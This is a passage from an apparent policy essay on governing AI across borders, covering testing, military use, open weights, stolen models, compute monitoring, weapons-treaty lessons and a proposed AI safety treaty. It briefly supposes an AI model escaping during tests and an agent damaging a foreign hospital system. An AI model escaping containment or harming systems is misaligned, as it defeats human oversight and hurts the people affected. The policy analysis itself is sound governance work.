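A rule that requires more tests before release could therefore increase the danger unless it also governs how companies run the tests. Importers could require developers to isolate and monitor models during tests, and to report any escape. The EU's AI Act already does something like this for the riskiest general-purpose models. Their providers must manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Act does not cover research and testing as such before a model goes into service or on the market. If a company abandoned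 a model after a disastrous test, the model might never come under the Act.

Other governments cannot know about such tests in advance, set conditions on them or stop them. They may be able to hold the company accountable afterwards, especially if it has an office or property in their territory.

### Military and intelligence use

A government that builds AI for its own armed forces needs no other country's permission. It can, in principle, know what its systems do, set conditions on them and stop them. Whether anyone can hold it answerable depends on its own courts and parliament. Other governments cannot do any of these four things, and trade law does not help them because it exempts military supplies.

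Foreign customers might achieve little by pressing AI suppliers to limit military use. After Anthropic resisted some military uses on safety grounds, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A coalition of customers that demanded such limits would be asking companies to defy their own government while a competitor waited to take the contract. Its members would probably also want exemptions for their own armies. Only an agreement between governments could cover military AI.

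### Open weights

A company that gives away a model's weights makes no sale for trade rules to cover, but it may sell other things. Importing countries could refuse its paid services unless it tested its models before releasing the weights. After the release, they could set conditions for businesses that run the model for paying customers, but they could not reach a person who runs it on a private machine.

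In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access to open models may make the world less safe. Few countries can train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud data centres with the specialised chips that AI needs. Other countries can download an open model and adapt it to their own languages and laws. If richer countries close off this option without offering another, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

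His evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Both cases show that people evade restrictions. But the chips and online chatbots were already available, whereas nobody can download a model whose weights no one has released or stolen. His argument is stronger for models that are already public, and for bans by a single country while others continue to publish models.

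The opposing argument is that releasing a model for download leaves no supplier that a government can hold responsible for its use. The supplier of a hosted model can watch for misuse, suspend a customer or repair a fault, and a government can order it to do so. Once people have downloaded copies, the government can no longer stop the model's use and loses much of its ability to know who is using it.

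Gomes notes that the EU's revised law on defective products can still make businesses liable for modified models they deploy. But he concedes that liability does little about people who misuse a model without a commercial motive, a group that includes most of the people a government would fear. He also accepts that open models cannot benefit poorer countries without the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

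The weight each argument deserves depends on what the model can do. For a model that translates school textbooks or helps farmers, losing the supplier does little harm, while losing access may do a good deal. For one that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a single release could harm every country. Gomes describes an alternative that would suit the second kind of model better, in which poorer countries get subsidised access to models in monitored data centres. He prefers open release combined with safeguards built into chips, but the chips people already own would not have those safeguards.

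### Stolen models and uninvited agents

A stolen model poses the same problems as an open-weight one, and the government may not know that anyone has it. A criminal gang or an intelligence service can use the model without selling anything, so trade rules are most useful before the theft. Importing countries could require a developer to pass a security audit, much as American regulators inspect the computer security of nuclear power plants. After a theft, these countries could exclude any company that sold a service based on the stolen model.

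Agents can also affect a country where their developer has no customers. Australia had some leverage over OpenAI after the Medicare breach because the company wanted to do business there. If a developer sold only in the United States and its agent damaged a hospital system in Kenya, Kenya would have no sales to threaten. It would lack all four abilities unless the American government helped. A coalition could give Kenya some protection by requiring its members' suppliers to monitor their agents everywhere and report harm to any country, including non-members.

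### Tools for things that nobody sells

Governments have other tools for activities that involve no trade, and inspection is the most direct. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin inspecting data centres now, and inspection has the strongest precedent in existing agreements. But it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding inspections, meant to detect deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

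Reporting duties are much less of a burden. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and California gives them 15 days, but both allow only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The duties cover incidents that involve internal models, but a company can report only what it has noticed. Employees can reveal some of what company reports miss. California protects certain staff who report dangers, while New York's law has no such provision. The public learned about the latest debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI from people who spoke to a journalist, which suggests that inspectors should interview staff as well as read company reports.

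Monitoring computing power can show that someone may be training a powerful model, even if nobody plans to sell it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They think watching known data centres is feasible because governments could shut one down if monitoring left doubts about it. Tracking new chips is feasible because very few companies make advanced chips or the machines and memory needed for them. Finding undeclared chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

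The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million would be enough for 45 training runs of 100,000 chips each if one organisation could gather them, but they have many owners. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15% of all advanced AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether monitoring is technically possible, not whether governments would accept it.

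Hotlines can keep an accident from becoming a war, though they don't prevent accidents or attacks. This makes them useful for military AI and stray agents, where a government may have only minutes to decide whether an intrusion was deliberate. A wider agreement would need a hotline open to more governments than those of the United States and China.

### Lessons from weapons agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements, most of which deal with technologies with both civilian and military uses.

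| Arrangement | How members check on one another | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors visit nuclear sites and report violations | An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms | Each side inspects the other, uses satellites and exchanges data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
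| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors make routine visits and can investigate suspected violations at short notice | Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Members exchange information, without inspections | Russia used the need for consensus to block updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members report on themselves | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff |

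Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system of checks, and Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991, from defectors. An attempt to add checks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the checks would still miss hidden work, and there was also concern that they could expose companies' secrets. AI developers could raise both objections to checks on their own work.

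Verification alone was not enough. In Syria, inspectors found violations, but Russia used its UN Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government. The IAEA also depends on the Council to act on its findings. The Council did impose sanctions on Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and Iran later began to reduce its compliance.

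Iran's case suggests that trade and security agreements can work together, because countries can use trade sanctions to act on the evidence inspectors gather. But in that case the strongest countries were putting pressure on a weaker one. Nobody could have used the same sanctions against the United States or Russia, and the countries that most need to accept AI inspections are the United States and China.

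Agreements also attract members by offering benefits. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear power, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons trains specialists in chemical safety. An AI agreement could offer access to models and computing power, which India and many poorer countries already want.

The five cases show that even a well-designed inspection system can fail when a powerful member stops cooperating, but they are too few to show which features make an agreement succeed.

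### A treaty on development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI agreements and adds its own, a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not the developer sold it.

Public AI safety institutes would examine these models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If an institute judged a risk unacceptable, the government responsible would have to pause the model's development. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would identify their customers and report how much each one used, and inspectors could visit data centres. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models in the treaty, which they say would need both the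 United States and China to be effective.

This would cover much of what trade rules miss, including internal models and training. It has some difficulties of its own:

- The threshold is hard to set. The proposals in the review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and any figure would need regular revision.
- Nobody can yet certify that a model is safe. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot do this, so a decision to pause would rest on incomplete evidence.
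- Each institute might have to examine its own country's most sensitive models, while other countries relied on the results. An American institute would then decide whether to pause an American company's work.

China and the United States, the two essential members, are also unlikely to join soon. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training, and that the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home.

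Scholefield and colleagues therefore recommend measures that countries can adopt first, including security audits, customer checks by computing providers and incident reports. They also consider trade one of the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. A coalition could, for example, open its market only to companies that accept the treaty's audits. This would give companies a reason to let auditors into their laboratories, but their governments could still forbid it, and the audits would still not reach military projects.

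### Which tool covers what

The table assumes that importing countries make full use of their markets and that a security agreement includes inspections and a duty to report incidents. Export controls here include licences for chips and models.

| Activity | Trade rules | Export controls | Security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to a model abroad | Cover it directly | Let the exporting government cut off supply | Could require tests first |
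| Using a model only inside the company | Only if the company also sells abroad and accepts oversight | Can limit a foreign developer's chips | Covers it through audits and inspections |
| Training and testing | Can set conditions for companies that hope to sell | Can limit a foreign developer's chips | Covers large projects that inspectors can find |
| Military and intelligence use | Do not cover it | Can slow a rival, not the exporter itself | Covers it only if governments agree to include it |
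| Releasing a model's weights | Can put pressure on developers with paid services | Could require a licence before release | Could require tests before release |
| Using weights that are already public | Cover only businesses that sell services | Cannot recall copies | Cannot recall copies, but can spread warnings |
| Stealing a model and using it | Can require good security beforehand and ban services based on it | Can limit the thief's chips | Can set security standards and help countries respond |
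| Agents that harm a country without customers | Only if other countries use their markets to help | Offer little protection | Can require monitoring, reports and a hotline |
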